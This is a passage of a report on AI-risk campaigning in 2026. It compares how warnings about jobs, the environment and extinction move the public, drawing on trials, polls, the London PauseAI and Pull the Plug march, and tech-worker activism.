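Extinction also came last in a British trial, but jobs did less well. The research organisation Social Change Lab ran the trial in March 2026 with 3,467 adults, who read about harms from AI and reported how willing they were to act. According to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026), an essay by a technology entrepreneur on the Effective Altruism Forum, environmental harms scored 100 on the trial's index, jobs 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. These scores are not percentages of people willing to act. More than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation.

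Jobs did better than extinction in both studies. They came first in the American test but trailed the environment in the British one, perhaps partly because the American test had no environmental theme. The countries and the questions also differed.

People can also worry about AI without being willing to act. The Contentious Politics of AI Network's *Monthly contestation updates* (2026) report Social Change Lab's finding that AI-enabled warfare caused the most concern. In its Manifund funding proposal, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, Social Change Lab acknowledged that messages that work in a controlled experiment may not get people to turn out in real life.

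Warnings about jobs don't always work either. In March 2024 researchers told randomly chosen groups of Americans that AI able to replace workers in many professions would arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060, and gave another group no date. Even the 2026 date did little to make people worry about their jobs, according to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI*. Anil Menon, a professor who worked on the study, called Americans' beliefs about automation "stubborn".

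### The closest test of the pairing

In July and August 2026 the research firm Engagious tested a script that put jobs and catastrophe in the same argument. In these dial tests, conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women turned a dial as they listened to show how they were reacting. According to Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), the plan was to start with concerns people already had, such as jobs, data centres and harm to children, use the credibility this earned to introduce catastrophic risks, and then turn to regulation.

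That wasn't enough in the July round, when the script supported its claims about catastrophe with warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei. Liberals found the warnings fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the August round, Engagious replaced them with the story of the Hugging Face break-in. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that the change had a "sizable persuasive effect" and made the future risks seem plausible.

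If that is right, talking about jobs first gets people to listen but doesn't make extinction believable, and a real incident does more to convince them. The organisers of the July march could not have cited the break-in, because OpenAI disclosed it ten days after the march.

The evidence is suggestive at best, because these were focus groups and no comparison group heard about extinction without jobs. Engagious also made other changes between the rounds. For the August script, it added an admission that the risks sounded like science fiction, and it replaced a claim that AI makes people dumber with one that AI is dehumanising, which scored much better.

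Participants in the first round supported all six policies Engagious put to them, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. The policies included government testing and a "kill switch" for AI systems. A campaigner who wants these policies may not need to persuade anyone that AI could cause extinction. The six did not include a pause, which is much harder to justify to someone who thinks the worst outcomes are fantasy.

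Some evidence suggests that warnings about extinction can persuade people without being paired with warnings about jobs, if people are willing to listen. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed 89 people before and after a talk and discussion at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Among those who knew little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate of the danger and nobody lowered it. None of the self-described experts raised their estimate, and 20% lowered it. After the event, the median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would lead to extinction or severe disempowerment was 70%.

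These people had chosen to attend, and Soares wrote the book with Eliezer Yudkowsky, so the 70% figure is not evidence of what the general public thinks. But an audience at a long discussion can hear the steps of the argument and raise objections, while someone who passes a march on Fourth Street sees only a banner.

### What American voters worry about

Polls show that many Americans accept the claim that AI could cause human extinction, but few treat AI as a top political issue. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports on a survey of 3,008 registered voters from 29 May to 3 June 2026. In it, 27% said AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% of all voters named AI as one of their top two issues.

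The headline's 25% are the voters who expect extinction but do not rank AI among their top issues. About another 2% of voters expect extinction and do rank AI among their top issues, which is roughly one in 14 of those who expect extinction. Among everyone else, about one in 18 ranked AI as a top issue. The gap is small and the figures are rounded, so the difference means little. Believing that AI will probably end humanity seems to make hardly any difference to whether a voter treats it as a priority.

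Job loss worries more people, though they often see it as distant. Blue Rose Research (2026) surveyed 6,594 people in March and found that voters were concerned about AI job losses even if they did not see them as an immediate threat. One question asked about the government's lack of a plan to protect workers, which can trouble people who feel safe in their own jobs. Of the respondents, 57% said AI was moving too fast, 26% said the pace was right and 2% said it was too slow. A later Pew poll also found that job replacement over the next 20 years was the main fear, according to TechRadar's *Over half of Americans are concerned about AI in daily life*.

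The Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* covers both kinds of fear in one question. Respondents rated "replacement" and "extinction" as the top reasons not to develop advanced AI, though "replacement" could mean losing a job or something much broader. The institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, also found that 64% wanted an immediate pause on advanced AI until someone proves it safe. A large majority therefore supported something close to what the marchers wanted, but agreeing with a pollster requires no sacrifice, and the question did not mention what a pause might do to share prices or jobs.

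It is harder to say whether fear of losing control is growing. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* says the Seismic Foundation, which studies public opinion on AI, found that concern about this fell from 67% to 36% in two years. Trippenbach and colleagues, two of whom work at Seismic, describe the concern as steady at around 60%.

### The London coalition march

On 28 February 2026, two groups with different priorities marched together past the London offices of OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind. PauseAI UK concentrates on the dangers of future AI, while Pull the Plug is mainly concerned with existing harms and wants citizens' assemblies with legal force to decide how AI develops. A former film story editor and a co-founder of the climate group Extinction Rebellion had started Pull the Plug a few months before the march. The two groups called the event the March Against The Machines,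 according to Real Media's *Pull the Plug*.

Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* reports about 300 people at the peak, and Pull the Plug counted 500 over the whole day, including a discussion afterwards. A PauseAI protest the previous summer drew only a few dozen. The organisers say the two groups turned out in about equal numbers. If so, PauseAI brought perhaps 150 people, and the alliance doubled the crowd.

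Jobs were one concern among many. Outside Meta, the crowd shouted "no" when asked whether they trusted technology companies to protect their jobs, their data and their children. Three picture-book makers complained that AI was copying their work and replacing them. But the environment was among the most common subjects, which fits Social Change Lab's trial. Another marcher worried about human extinction, though he doubted that today's models had anything like catastrophic capabilities.

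The groups could march together because their shared message was simple. "We do not agree on everything", PauseAI's chief executive, Maxime Fournes, told the crowd, before saying that they had all reached the same conclusion, "slow down". That message leaves much of the policy unsettled. A citizens' assembly, for example, might hear all the evidence and vote for stricter rules on data centres but no pause. Frieda Lurken, one of Pull the Plug's founders, told Transformer that present harms and less likely but very serious future ones "don't have to be played out against each other". That was true that afternoon, when the two groups did not have to choose between their policies.

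Some campaigners take encouragement from the climate movement, which made a long-term risk tangible by tying it to immediate harms such as traffic pollution, as Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* points out. The comparison is slightly too favourable to AI campaigners, because taking petrol cars off the road reduces both pollution and warming, while a pause on frontier models would do much less about layoffs than about loss of control.

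### A forecast about mass protest

In July 2025 a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum estimated about a one-in-three chance that some event within two years would make millions of people worldwide angry enough to support protests against AI. The writer thought the trigger would most likely be AI replacing workers on a large scale, or possibly a badly run government surveillance scheme, rather than existential risk.

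The forecast has until July 2027 to come true. None of the Bay Area protests of 2026 came close to that scale, and they give mixed evidence about the trigger. The march about extinction drew a larger crowd than the Google rally, but the Google petition had more than ten times as many signatures as the march had people. The forecast's main claim remains untested, because the layoffs behind that petition were far smaller than the upheaval it predicted.

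Data centres, which the forecast did not mention as a trigger, have produced the widest opposition so far. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* reports that more than 800 community groups in 49 American states were organising against them in 2026. The essay contrasts the 300 people in London with a petition in a small Pennsylvania town, where more than 1,800 signatures stopped a data centre. Signing a petition is much easier than marching, so only the outcomes are comparable. The residents were asking a local authority to refuse one building, which it could do without waiting for China to act.

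### What moves a technology company

Besides seeking public support, employees can press their companies directly. In *$100,000 or the Robot Gets It! Tech Workers’ Resistance Guide*, Abdalla (2025) examined how well this works by analysing worker actions at Google and Microsoft reported in American newspapers, and by consulting current and former activists about the risks and effects of different tactics.

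Worker protests have sometimes succeeded, as when Google cancelled Project Dragonfly, its plan for a censored search engine in China. But successes have become rarer, partly because the companies have adapted by retaliating more against workers and signing contracts that prevent them from cancelling projects under pressure from staff. Abdalla's record is incomplete because newspapers miss small protests and quiet concessions, but the decline fits the experience of the Google petitioners, who were still asking for a guaranteed minimum severance after 18 months.

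Only part of this carries over to a march of a few hundred people. Nurses and novelists who march don't risk retaliation at work, but they also can't stop work at OpenAI. Its employees can, and strikes show how much leverage that gives workers. In early 2026, 15,000 nurses in New York went on strike with AI among the issues and won safeguards against it in their contracts for the first time, according to The Contentious Politics of AI Network. The San Francisco marchers had no similar way to put financial pressure on companies that refused their demands.

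Companies that have adapted to protests by their own engineers can probably wait out a Saturday march too, especially if they can say that they already support slowing down in principle.

Abdalla argues that tech workers could benefit from a "radical flank", a more extreme group whose demands make moderate ones look reasonable. The workers' own activism is mild by the standards of labour history, even when it seems radical to their employers. The same effect could help the marchers, since a chief executive who hears Stop AI demand the immediate closure of OpenAI might find a conditional pause attractive. But Leicht notes that radicals help moderates only when people can tell the two apart, so a passer-by would have to know that Stop AI and Stop the AI Race are different organisations.
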